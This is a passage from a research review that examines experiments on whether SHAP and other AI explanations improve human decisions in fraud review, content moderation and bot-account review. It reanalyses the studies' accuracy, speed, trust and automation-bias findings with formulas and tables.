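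### Real fraud rates and fake explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same three analysts to review new payments. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's normal queue, and the analysts could escalate a case as they would at work. They reviewed 500 payments in each condition. The study also included two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features picked at random and the other listing features that couldn't matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. If the fake explanations had the same effect as SHAP, the content of the SHAP charts couldn't be the cause of that effect.

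This time the score raised accuracy by nearly six points instead of lowering it, and adding SHAP explanations brought no further improvement. The two studies' results may differ because of how much fraud the analysts expected. Analysts used to seeing 15% fraud will probably approve too many payments when half of them are fraudulent, and a model's score may not correct that habit.

With so little fraud, however, accuracy is a poor measure. Somebody who approved every payment without looking would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The team therefore relied mainly on the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With the values they chose, this is

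$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{3\,V_{\text{missed}} + 0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the total value of the fraudulent payments that an analyst approved, $V_{\text{blocked}}$ the value of the legitimate payments they rejected, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ the value of all the legitimate payments. The 4 stands for the sale itself plus future purchases worth three times as much. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the future purchases ($0.5 + 0.1 \times 3$). The 3 reflects the analysts' view that missed fraud has serious consequences, including penalties from card companies.

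For example, take 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. An analyst who misses seven frauds and blocks ten legitimate payments loses

$$\frac{3(700) + 0.8(1{,}000)}{4(8{,}500)} \approx 8.5\%$$

of the possible revenue. Somebody who approved everything would lose 13.2%. By this measure the analysts' work was clearly worthwhile, but no explanation significantly improved on the score. The loss was 9.7% with SHAP, 8.9% with the score alone and 9.0% with random features.

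SHAP made the analysts significantly slower than the score alone, by 16 seconds a case. Six of those seconds come from a ten-minute penalty the team added for every escalated payment. Analysts escalated 3.2% of cases with SHAP and 2.2% with the score alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the penalty, the averages are about 38 seconds for the score, 48 for SHAP and 49 for random features. An extra panel on the screen seems to take about ten seconds to deal with, whatever it contains. The analysts also saw SHAP before the other explanations and the random features last, and by then they may have learned to skip explanations.

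Interviews afterwards support this. One analyst stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and was much faster as a result, while another read and double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, and information about how accurate earlier explanations had been. They also said that analysts normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment didn't provide. With feedback, they might have learned when to rely on the charts.

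The retailer's costs are almost the reverse of those assumed earlier for bots. Missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a good customer, so an analyst should reject a payment if the probability of fraud is above

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 3} \approx 21\%$$

compared with the 80% calculated earlier for suspending an account. This affects how to read the results. With SHAP, the analysts caught 38% of the fraud instead of 49%, but they also blocked fewer legitimate payments (10.6% instead of 12%). Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so either change may be chance.

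If we apply the penalties assumed for bots to the same decisions, counting 1 for a missed case and 4 for a wrongful block, the total per 100 payments is about 48 for the score alone, 45 for SHAP and 43 for random features. Since random features did at least as well as SHAP, the small improvement over the score alone is not evidence that SHAP's explanations helped. Any panel of features may have made the analysts a little more lenient, and leniency reduces the total more when wrongful blocks are penalized more heavily.

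### Eight versions of SHAP

The largest of these studies, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, tested whether the choice of SHAP version matters to the people who use it. Its 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. Most of the others knew a good deal about the technology, and 25 of the 37 had encountered Shapley values before.

The participants reviewed cases from five datasets, with 6 to 54 features each, covering health risks in pregnancy, two kinds of credit, income, and real card payments from a private source. For each case they saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the underlying data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.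 The version of SHAP varied at random from case to case, and some cases came without an explanation, but everything else on the screen stayed the same.

The eight versions differ only in how they fill in unknown features. The table gives odds ratios, with standard errors in brackets. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

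| Version | Unknown features filled in with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero baseline | zeros | 1.04 (0.20) | 1.20 (0.15) | 0.57 (0.06) |
| mean baseline | each feature's average | 1.05 (0.21) | 1.49 (0.19) | 1.17 (0.14) |
| uniform | any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 (0.16) | 1.02 (0.13) | 0.79 (0.09) |
| marginal | values from one background case | 0.76 (0.14) | 1.11 (0.14) | 1.18 (0.14) |
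| joint-marginal | each value from a separate background case | 1.19 (0.23) | 1.20 (0.16) | 1.52 (0.19) |
| conditional | values from cases similar on the known features | 0.99 (0.19) | 1.58 (0.20) | 1.23 (0.14) |
| counterfactual | values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 (0.20) | 1.55 (0.20) | 1.25 (0.16) |
| filtered conditional | values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.15) | 1.30 (0.16) | 0.68 (0.08) |

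The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of $0.75/0.25 = 3$ of being right. An odds ratio says what to multiply the odds by, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. To get back to a probability, divide the new odds by one plus the new odds:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\text{OR} \times \text{odds}}{1 + \text{OR} \times \text{odds}}$$

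For conditional SHAP, the odds ratio for accuracy is 0.99, which would change an illustrative accuracy of 75% to 74.8%. The standard error of 0.19 gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44, which would change the same 75% to between 67% and 81%. The study therefore found no evidence that conditional SHAP changes accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a modest gain or loss.

The same holds for the other seven versions. The most favourable estimate is for joint-marginal SHAP, which would raise accuracy from 75% to 78%, with an interval from 71% to 84%. The least favourable is for marginal SHAP, at 70%, with an interval from 61% to 77%. Marginal SHAP seems best suited to reviewers in theory, so a more precise estimate would have been useful.

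Settling whether SHAP explanations help reviewers would take a much larger study. If the reviews were spread evenly over the nine conditions, there were about 415 in each. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 78% would require roughly 3,100 reviews per condition, even if every review were independent. Such a rise could be worth having, since it would mean about 280 fewer wrong decisions on the invented platform with 9,250 flags.

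The effect on confidence is easier to see. For conditional SHAP, the odds ratio is 1.58 (interval about 1.23 to 2.02). If people without an explanation were strongly confident in 30% of their decisions, this would raise the share to about 40%. Counterfactual SHAP and the mean baseline had similar effects, and all three would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight versions. Uniform SHAP had almost no effect, and marginal SHAP had a small effect that could be due to chance, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as consistent.

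No version reliably saved time. The zero baseline made a typical review about 16% longer, and uniform SHAP made it about 11% longer. Professional analysts were about 12% faster than the other reviewers but no more accurate. That comparison pools all their reviews, so it doesn't show whether SHAP helped professionals more or less than the others.

Participants rated joint-marginal SHAP as the clearest, although it ignores all correlations and so produces even more impossible combinations than marginal SHAP. People evidently can't tell from a chart how realistic the calculation behind it was. Participants tended to find filtered conditional SHAP confusing, even though it concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to follow. In general, the standard automatic measures of explanation quality didn't predict which explanations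 people would find clear or reassuring.

The charts used estimated SHAP values, which weakens the comparison between versions. Exact values take too long to compute in a live fraud system, so the team trained neural networks to estimate them. The estimates had the same top feature as a slower, more precise calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline and 80% for marginal SHAP, but only 63% for conditional SHAP and 53% for counterfactual SHAP. The longest bar on a conditional SHAP chart may therefore have belonged to the wrong feature in more than a third of cases. Conditional and counterfactual SHAP also had the greatest effect on confidence. The results describe how people respond to fast approximations, and more accurate charts might have been more useful, or at least persuasive in a different way.

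### Does more confidence mean automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the higher confidence and unchanged accuracy as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Their concern is reasonable, but their results don't establish that automation bias occurred.

Greater confidence alone doesn't show automation bias. Someone can become more confident because the chart shows features they had already noticed, without following the model more often. To show automation bias, a study would have to find that explanations made people agree with the model more often when it was wrong. The published odds ratios don't separate cases where the model was wrong from cases where it was right, but the team has released the individual reviews, so other researchers could check.

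Higher confidence can be justified. If reviewers are right 75% of the time but feel only 60% sure, raising their confidence toward 75% makes it more accurate. The study rated confidence as "weak", "moderate" or "strong", which don't correspond to specific percentages, so we can't tell whether participants were overconfident to begin with. Their confidence tended to be lower when the model's score was further from the truth, which suggests they had some sense of when the score was wrong.

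Amarasinghe and colleagues found a similar gap between what people reported and what they did. The three analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The rise for SHAP wasn't significant, although SHAP significantly increased the share of cases in which they thought they had good information, from 54% to 64%. The analysts would probably have passed fewer cases to a senior colleague if they had felt surer, but the escalation rate didn't fall. They also rated the fake explanations much worse than the real ones, yet their decisions were about as good with either kind.

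*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on whether people follow bad advice. The 283 online participants predicted which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI's suggestions were correct about 73% of the time. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw each feature's importance as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. The bar charts and the text came from SHAP.

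Participants' first choices were correct 65.5% of the time and their final ones 72.3%, so the AI's suggestions helped, although people with the AI did no better than the AI alone. When the AI's suggestion differed from their first choice, participants switched 43% of the time. Bar charts and text made them switch more. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, though the 95% interval is very wide, from 2 to 22. For the reference participant in the statistical model, the probability of switching rises from about 36% to 79%. That is a little over twice as likely, not 6.5 times as likely, as Spillner and colleagues report.

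The extra switching was often toward wrong advice. People with no AI experience who saw text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Experienced participants who saw bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). Those who saw text did better, switching 37% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51% when it was right. This pattern looks like much stronger evidence of automation bias than a rise in confidence does.

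These results still don't prove that SHAP causes automation bias. The no-explanation and highlighting groups took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions. The bar-chart and text groups took part later, with a real model, so the difference in switching could come partly from the change of AI. The subgroups are small, and only about four of the AI's 15 suggestions were wrong. The participants weren't experts, and a professional who handles hundreds of cases might be harder to persuade, as the participants with AI experience sometimes were.

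Many participants barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the final choice. The researchers had hidden an instruction inside one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who received it missed it. That explanation belonged to the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everybody's first choice, so there was little reason to read closely. Across the study, participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them. A bot reviewer who already believes an account is fake will probably give a chart that supports the flag as little attention, and would then be unlikely to notice if the flag rested on a bad reason.

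### How independent are these results?

Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, employs five of the 2026 study's seven authors, six of the 2021 study's seven, and four of the nine on the study that revisited it. These studies mostly found no benefit from explanations, and that result is somewhat more credible because the company has a commercial reason to hope that explanations work.

Three of the five studies come from overlapping teams. Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro co-wrote all three, and two of them relied on the same analysts at the same retailer. Researchers elsewhere can't examine the payment data because it is private. The studies by Weerts and colleagues and by Spillner and colleagues have no connection with Feedzai, but their participants were mostly students or paid volunteers with no professional experience of the task. Across the five studies, the evidence on how professional fraud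 analysts respond to SHAP comes from at most eight people.

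## Do explanations help content moderators?

Explanations that show which part of a post is harmful and why have made professional moderators slightly faster, but not more accurate. Correct explanations have raised lay people's accuracy, and wrong ones have sometimes lowered it. Content moderation is more like bot review than card fraud review is, because moderators work for a social media platform and apply its rules. However, participants in these experiments judged posts or news stories instead of accounts, and the explanations weren't SHAP charts.

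### Moderators at Snapchat

In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw a generic explanation, the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw the post with a structured explanation, which marked words in the post and labelled their roles. For a post that compares immigrants to parasites, the structured explanation would mark "immigrants" as the target and the comparison as dehumanising.

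Calabrese and colleagues estimated the effect on speed with the model

$$t_{mp} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{mp} + \beta_2 L_p + u_m + \varepsilon_{mp}$$

where $t_{mp}$ is the time that moderator $m$ spent on post $p$, $E_{mp}$ is 1 if there was an explanation and 0 if there wasn't, $L_p$ is the length of the post, $u_m$ allows for each moderator's usual speed, and $\varepsilon_{mp}$ is the remaining variation. The effect of an explanation is $\beta_1$. For structured explanations it was −1.34 seconds, with a standard error of 0.32. For generic ones it was 0.02 seconds, with the same standard error.

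Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post, so the time saved is 7.4%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 11%. A moderator could therefore judge about 8% more posts in the same working time. This gain is small compared with the differences between moderators. Without explanations, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds a post and the slowest averaged 45.03.

The interval is probably too narrow as a forecast for other moderators, because the model accounts for differences in people's usual speed but not in how much explanations help them. With structured explanations, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower.

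All three moderators who became slower had started with structured explanations. Of the 16 who saw structured explanations later, seven became faster and none became slower. Nearly half of the moderators said that the posts differed from the ones they usually see, so they may have needed time to adjust in whichever setting they saw first. Because the team varied the order of the settings, this adjustment should have little effect on the overall estimate.

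Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation. Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%. These figures are hard to interpret because 90% of the posts broke the rules, so answering "violation" every time would have scored 90%. Accuracy was also measured against crowd workers' labels from an existing dataset, whereas a platform would normally treat its own moderators' decisions as correct.

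Every explanation presented the post as a violation, so the more useful test is whether explanations led moderators to judge harmless posts to be violations. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change on harmless posts, or on harmful posts with a wrong explanation. The 25 moderators each judged 80 harmless posts in each setting, for a total of 2,000 judgements per setting, so the test could have missed a change of one or two percentage points. The result is still encouraging, because false explanations didn't mislead the moderators much.

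The explanations were better than current software could have produced. The best available model for writing structured explanations had an F1 of only 53%, so the team used explanations from human annotators and deliberately added errors. In each setting, 10% of the posts were harmless but had a false explanation, and another 10% were harmful but had a wrong one. The 7.4% saving therefore applies to a system whose explanations are right 80% of the time.

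In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred structured explanations to generic ones. While 60% said they consistently took structured explanations into account, only 8% said so of generic ones, which most read only when in doubt. Experienced moderators already know the rules, so a reminder saves them no work. Structured explanations point out the relevant words, which moderators otherwise have to find themselves in every post.

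### Crowd workers and journalists

The other experiments recruited mainly from online panels. In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 Mechanical Turk workers moderated 30 posts. Some saw short explanations of what was prejudiced about a post or why it was harmless. Experts wrote the explanations for one group, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them for another.

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested the explanations most like SHAP. They asked 283 people on the website Prolific to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech. One group saw saliency maps, which used LIME to highlight the words that most influenced the classifier. Another saw counterfactuals, which were slightly rewritten tweets that the classifier no longer flagged.

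Two studies were about disinformation. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists rate the truthfulness of eight news items before and after seeing a simulated AI's rating. The AI's rating came alone, with highlighted passages and a readability grade, or with a written explanation. In *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) showed 344 people on Prolific an online discussion in which an AI had flagged two of six comments. One group saw only the flags, another could also open an explanation, and a third could open an explanation with a confidence score.

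*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations based on a claim's wording ("content") with explanations based on who made it and where ("social"). In the first experiment, 213 people on Prolific judged eight claims about COVID-19.

| Study | Accuracy | Time | Trust | Opinions of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | no significant change | 1.34 seconds a post faster with structured explanations | – | 84% preferred structured explanations |
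| Zhang and colleagues | 4.7 points higher with experts' texts | 4–5 seconds a post slower | – | about 78% said the texts made them more aware of subtle stereotypes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | higher with saliency maps than with counterfactuals | no overall difference reported | – | less discomfort with saliency maps than with no explanation |
| Schmitt and colleagues | with AI support: crowd workers from 73% to 82%, journalists from 88% to 89% | – | higher among crowd workers | more useful than the rating alone |
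| Bezzaoui and colleagues | – | – | lower with explanations | no change in usability or understandability |
| Gong and colleagues, first experiment | 58% with none, 73% with content, 71% with social | – | – | most useful when both kinds agreed |

A dash means that the outcome isn't among the study's main results.

### When accuracy rose

Most of the gains in accuracy combine the effects of an explanation and a hint about the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the experts wrote explanations that were always correct and either named a prejudice or stated that there was none, which gave participants the answer. Even then, participants judged only 64.1% of the difficult harmful posts correctly, and went against a correct explanation on the rest.

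The machine-written texts were right for only 60% of the same posts and helped much less. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 2.4 percentage points over no explanation, but their other figures imply no gain. Experts' texts raised accuracy by 7.2 points to 64.1%, which implies 56.9% without explanations, and the paper's table gives 56.4% with machine-written texts. One machine-written text called a prejudiced post harmless, and only 39.8% of the people who read it judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

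The control group in Gong and colleagues' first experiment saw no AI output, so those gains also include the benefit of getting any hint from the AI. The researchers kept only participants who passed a check that they had read the explanations, but a platform can't count on its moderators to read them. Participants who received both a content and a social explanation were 85% accurate when the two agreed. When the explanations disagreed, accuracy was 61%, about the same as with no explanation. This isn't surprising, because in a true/false task one of two conflicting explanations must be wrong and the reader doesn't know which.

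A second experiment, with 231 workers on Mechanical Turk, suggests that conflicting explanations can make people less accurate. Participants who saw them judged only 32–35% of COVID-19 claims and 22–29% of political claims correctly, depending on which kind of explanation came first, compared with 48% and 56% for participants who saw no explanation. One explanation in each conflicting pair was correct, so participants must have sided with the wrong one about two-thirds of the time or more. It isn't clear why they did so this often. Gong and colleagues conclude that conflicting explanations "do not significantly improve detection accuracy", which understates the problem. Their statistical tests excluded the group that saw no explanation.

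Schmitt and colleagues included a group that saw the AI's rating without an explanation, which is the comparison group that matters most for SHAP. But the rise in accuracy from 73% to 82% combines all three versions of the system, so it mainly shows that crowd workers benefited from the AI's advice. With that advice, they also did better than the AI alone, which was right about six of the eight items (75%).

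The reported tests don't establish the team's conclusion that written explanations helped crowd workers most. They compare crowd workers with journalists separately for each version. The journalists were significantly more accurate when both groups saw highlighted passages, but not when both saw written explanations or the rating alone. Only eight to ten journalists saw each version, so the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that crowd workers had become as accurate as journalists. A more informative test would have compared crowd workers who saw written explanations with those who saw only the rating. The journalists had little room to improve because they started at 88% accuracy.

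Nguyen and colleagues report that neither saliency maps nor counterfactuals significantly improved accuracy over no explanation. Saliency maps did better than counterfactuals, but the size of the difference is unclear because the averages in the paper don't match the effect size it reports. The team compared three pairs of conditions on five outcomes, which makes 15 comparisons even before they split participants by race. None of the significant overall results has a p-value below 0.02, so with this many comparisons, some of them could easily be due to chance.

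### Faster or slower?

Zhang and colleagues' explanations slowed people down, raising the median time per post by roughly 40%, from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Extra reading doesn't seem to be the reason, because another group also took about four seconds longer when shown only one or two words naming the people a post targeted. That group didn't become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think the explanations made people think harder, as intended.

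Snapchat's moderators may have become faster because they had more practice than Zhang and colleagues' participants. The moderators judged 800 posts with each kind of explanation, and the only ones who became slower with structured explanations had seen those first. Zhang and colleagues' participants judged 30 posts in total, 20 of them chosen to be difficult. The format probably matters too, since marks on the post direct moderators to the relevant words, while a separate text gives them more to read.

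*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a similar pilot in one of Google's live review queues, which handles user reports under more than 20 policies. For raters who opted in, a language model highlighted the keywords behind its verdict. They judged more than 500 items this way over two weeks, and their review times did not differ significantly from those for a similar number of items in the previous two weeks.

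The pilot could easily have missed a saving as small as the one at Snapchat. Suppose the standard deviation of review times is as large as their average, which is a guess. Comparing 500 items with another 500 then has a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{500}} \approx 12\%$$

of the average time, and Snapchat's saving was 7.4%. The comparison wasn't randomised either, so a change in the kind of content that users reported could have hidden an effect or created one.

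The two queues also differ in how often a flag is right. In the Snapchat experiment, 90% of the posts broke the rules, while at Google roughly 90% of user reports are inaccurate. Highlighting may save the most time when a post does break the rules, because the moderator can confirm the violation quickly but has to read all of a harmless post to clear it. The accuracy of bot flags could fall anywhere between these extremes, and about half of those on the invented platform are wrong.

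Studies of other systems for moderators have tested the explanations but not how they affect moderators. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a system that recommends removing, keeping or reviewing a Reddit comment, with a brief reason and a note of how far its component models agree. Its developers checked 120 explanations and found that all of them accurately reflected how the system reached its decisions. Moderators could still ignore such an explanation, or follow it when the decision was wrong.

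### Trust and perceived usefulness

Explanations had opposite effects on trust in the two disinformation studies. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers trusted the AI more when it gave highlights or a written explanation. Both crowd workers and journalists found these versions more useful than the rating alone. But crowd workers followed the AI more than journalists did on the two news items it got wrong. Schmitt and colleagues say written explanations in particular encourage blind trust. Two items are little evidence for this, but the concern fits what happened when people saw text explanations of student dropout predictions.

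In Bezzaoui and colleagues' study, people who could open an explanation had lower trust (a median of 4.58 out of 7) than those who saw only the flags (5.17). The researchers call this difference significant, but their table gives an adjusted p-value of 0.14. That looks like a misprint, because the test statistic in the same table implies a value of about 0.02. People who could open explanations also agreed less with the AI's flags (a median of 5 instead of 6), whether or not there was a confidence score.

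Bezzaoui and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their results don't show whether people agreed less with the AI because the explanations exposed bad flags or because they undermined correct ones. In their earlier focus group, all eight participants said it helped to see the passages behind the AI's verdict, but in the larger experiment, explanations improved neither understandability nor usability.

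Participants' usefulness ratings weren't a reliable guide to their accuracy either. In Gong and colleagues' first experiment, people rated conflicting explanations 4.84 out of 7 and content explanations alone 4.39, although they were 12 percentage points less accurate with the conflicting ones. The 84% preference among Snapchat's moderators is more convincing because they also worked faster with the option they preferred.

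Nguyen and colleagues found that reading the tweets made people feel worse, but only about half as much when they saw saliency maps as when they saw no explanation. The maps may have let them focus on a few words without taking in the whole message. Counterfactuals had no such benefit, and people who saw them agreed more with anti-Asian stereotypes afterwards than people who saw no explanation. People who review suspected bots mainly by looking at profile statistics probably need this protection less.

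### From posts to accounts

None of these experiments tested explanations of account features, so any conclusion about bot review is an inference. The structured explanations at Snapchat showed moderators where to look and why it mattered, while the generic ones gave only the reason. A SHAP bar for "friends growth rate" names a feature but doesn't show where to find it on the profile or why it suggests automation. I therefore expect it to save a reviewer less time than a marked phrase saves a moderator.

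A reviewer of suspected bots also has less to check than a moderator reading comments. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a classifier of toxic comments. When the classifier was right, SHAP gave high values to obvious insults. When it wrongly flagged a comment, SHAP sometimes gave a high value to a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. A moderator could discover that mistake by reading the sentence. A reviewer who sees a bar for friends growth rate can divide the friends count by the account's age, but this only confirms that the classifier had the right number. Marked words in a post can be the violation itself, whereas following people quickly is at most a sign that software might run the account.

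The closest match to account features is Gong and colleagues' social explanation, which described a speaker's job, party and record of accuracy. It helped about as much as the explanation of wording, so information about the source of a post can be useful. But it used full sentences about facts that readers could relate to what they already knew. A bar chart of growth rates would need some interpretation before it helped as much.

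Even if a good explanation sped up bot review, it is unclear how much time it would save. On the invented platform, a saving of 7.4% would cut the 770 hours of checking by 57 hours, but a saving of 1.34 seconds per flag would cut it by less than 3.5 hours. The smaller saving seems more likely if reviewers spend most of their time reading an account's posts and looking at its contacts, because a chart of profile features doesn't shorten that work.

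## Why do explanations often leave accuracy unchanged, and what might help more?

Explanations often leave accuracy unchanged because they make people more likely to follow a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Seeing how the model did on similar cases may help more, though the evidence comes from one small study. Bot researchers have proposed other kinds of explanation, but nobody seems to have tested whether they improve reviewers' decisions.

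### What an explanation has to change

Suppose a classifier flags 100 accounts, of which 80 are bots and 20 are human. A reviewer who sees only the scores accepts 60 of the correct flags and 10 of the wrong ones. Seeing explanations leads her to accept 8 more correct flags and 8 more wrong ones.

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong flags accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
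| Agreement with the model | 70% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Share of accepted flags that are correct | 86% | 79% |

Her accuracy stays the same, but the people whose accounts she reviews are worse off. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed bot, the total harm from her mistakes rises from 60 to 84. The platform would now do slightly better to suspend every flagged account without review, since 80% of the flags are correct.

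In general, if a share $q$ of flags is correct, and an explanation changes the acceptance rate by $\Delta a$ for correct flags and $\Delta b$ for wrong ones, accuracy changes by

$$q\,\Delta a - (1-q)\,\Delta b$$

Here that is $0.8(0.10) - 0.2(0.40) = 0$. A reviewer who accepts more of the correct flags and rejects more of the wrong ones will become more accurate. If she improves in only one of these ways, whether her accuracy rises depends on $q$.

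For example, an explanation might make her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any flag, correct or not. If 80% of flags were correct, her accuracy would rise by six points, although she would be no better at telling bots from humans. On the invented platform, where 49% of flags are correct, her accuracy would fall by 0.2 points. An explanation that is merely persuasive can therefore look useful in an experiment where the model is usually right.

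### The same pattern in real decisions

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a study that closely resembled the invented example. They recruited 26 people, most of them familiar with machine learning. Half predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed which of five professions a short biography described. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of feature weights from LIME. For the other eight, it was the two most similar training cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

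The published breakdown gives the following numbers of correct answers before and after participants saw the AI's output:

| Task and explanation | AI right (65 answers) | AI wrong (39 answers) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, feature weights | 48 → 56 | 14 → 7 | +1 |
| income, similar cases | 47 → 59 | 18 → 15 | +9 |
| biographies, feature weights | 47 → 58 | 17 → 9 | +3 |
| biographies, similar cases | 41 → 55 | 20 → 19 | +13 |

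When people saw feature weights, the AI's correct predictions raised their accuracy and its wrong ones lowered it almost as much. When they saw similar cases instead, the gain was slightly larger and the loss much smaller. This suggests that similar cases worked better than feature weights. The study can't show what either explanation added to the AI's prediction, because nobody saw the prediction without an explanation.

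On a set of cases that researchers had deliberately chosen to include many of the AI's mistakes, people who saw similar cases were right 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the AI. On ordinary cases, the AI was right 80.8% of the time about income and 75.4% about professions. If people were right as often as in the study when the AI was right, and as often as in the study when it was wrong, their accuracy on ordinary cases would be 80.7% and 75.8%, about the same as the AI's. People who see similar cases might therefore do better than the AI only where it makes many mistakes, as the classifier does on the invented platform.

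Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran a larger experiment that included the missing control group. They asked 300 Mechanical Turk workers to predict either people's incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an "anchor", a rule that is enough to determine the AI's prediction for similar cases even if other features change. Every participant judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

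The AI improved people's income predictions but not their predictions about reoffending. Adding the rule made no significant difference to accuracy on either task, or to how well people distinguished the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The team designed the experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

### Do people read them?

The simplest account of these results is that people pay too little attention to explanations. In the student dropout study, for example, 87% of participants missed a hidden instruction. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe two earlier studies on this problem. Buçinca and colleagues found that making people slow down and think improved their use of AI advice, although they liked the system less. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the AI's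 answer, so they may skip the check deliberately.

Someone who reviews bot flags may have good reason to skip the SHAP charts. Suppose each chart takes ten seconds to read, 20% of flags are wrong, and reading the charts exposes one in ten of those mistakes. The reviewer would then spend over eight minutes reading 50 charts, on average, to catch one mistake. That time could be well worth it to the account's owner, but the reviewer is the one who spends it and may have a quota to meet.

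Inattention can't fully explain this, however. Chen, Liao and colleagues had participants think aloud while they looked at the explanations, yet in 18 cases a participant who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong prediction and its feature weights. In eight of these cases, the participant said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation reasonable. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

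Those four cases undermine a common argument for explanations, that people will reject a prediction when they see bad reasons for it. A reviewer may notice from a chart that the classifier gave too much weight to digits in a screen name and still accept the flag. She might assume that other evidence supports the flag, or she might have no better answer of her own.

Chen, Liao and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which feature-based explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often than the predictions alone did. Alufaisan and colleagues' results show that this doesn't always happen. Results for example-based explanations are also mixed. In one experiment by Wang and Yin, they did worse than feature weights, while in others they helped people detect a model's errors. The experiments used different tasks and chose the examples in different ways, so they don't establish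 that examples are generally better.

### Can the reviewer check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. For instance, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can check by multiplying them. The paper argues that people can't verify most decisions this easily, whatever kind of explanation they get.

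A SHAP chart lets a reviewer check only that the classifier received the right input values, not that the account is a bot. Links to 40 accounts that posted the same sentence in the same second would be much stronger evidence, and she could check them herself. They still wouldn't prove that software ran the accounts, since people can also coordinate their posts.

Fok also distinguishes between judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately by the outcome and judging it by the strategy they used. A reviewer who accepts a flag that is very likely to be correct may have followed a good strategy even if the account turns out to be human. This distinction is useful in bot detection because reviewers often never learn whether an account was a bot.

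Explanations seem able to help even when they don't verify an answer. The similar cases in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study, for example, showed where the AI was unreliable. Across the two tasks, people who saw similar cases made 78 decisions in which the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and people gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. They did so in only 14 of the other 55. When the AI's prediction was right, it had never been wrong about both similar cases.

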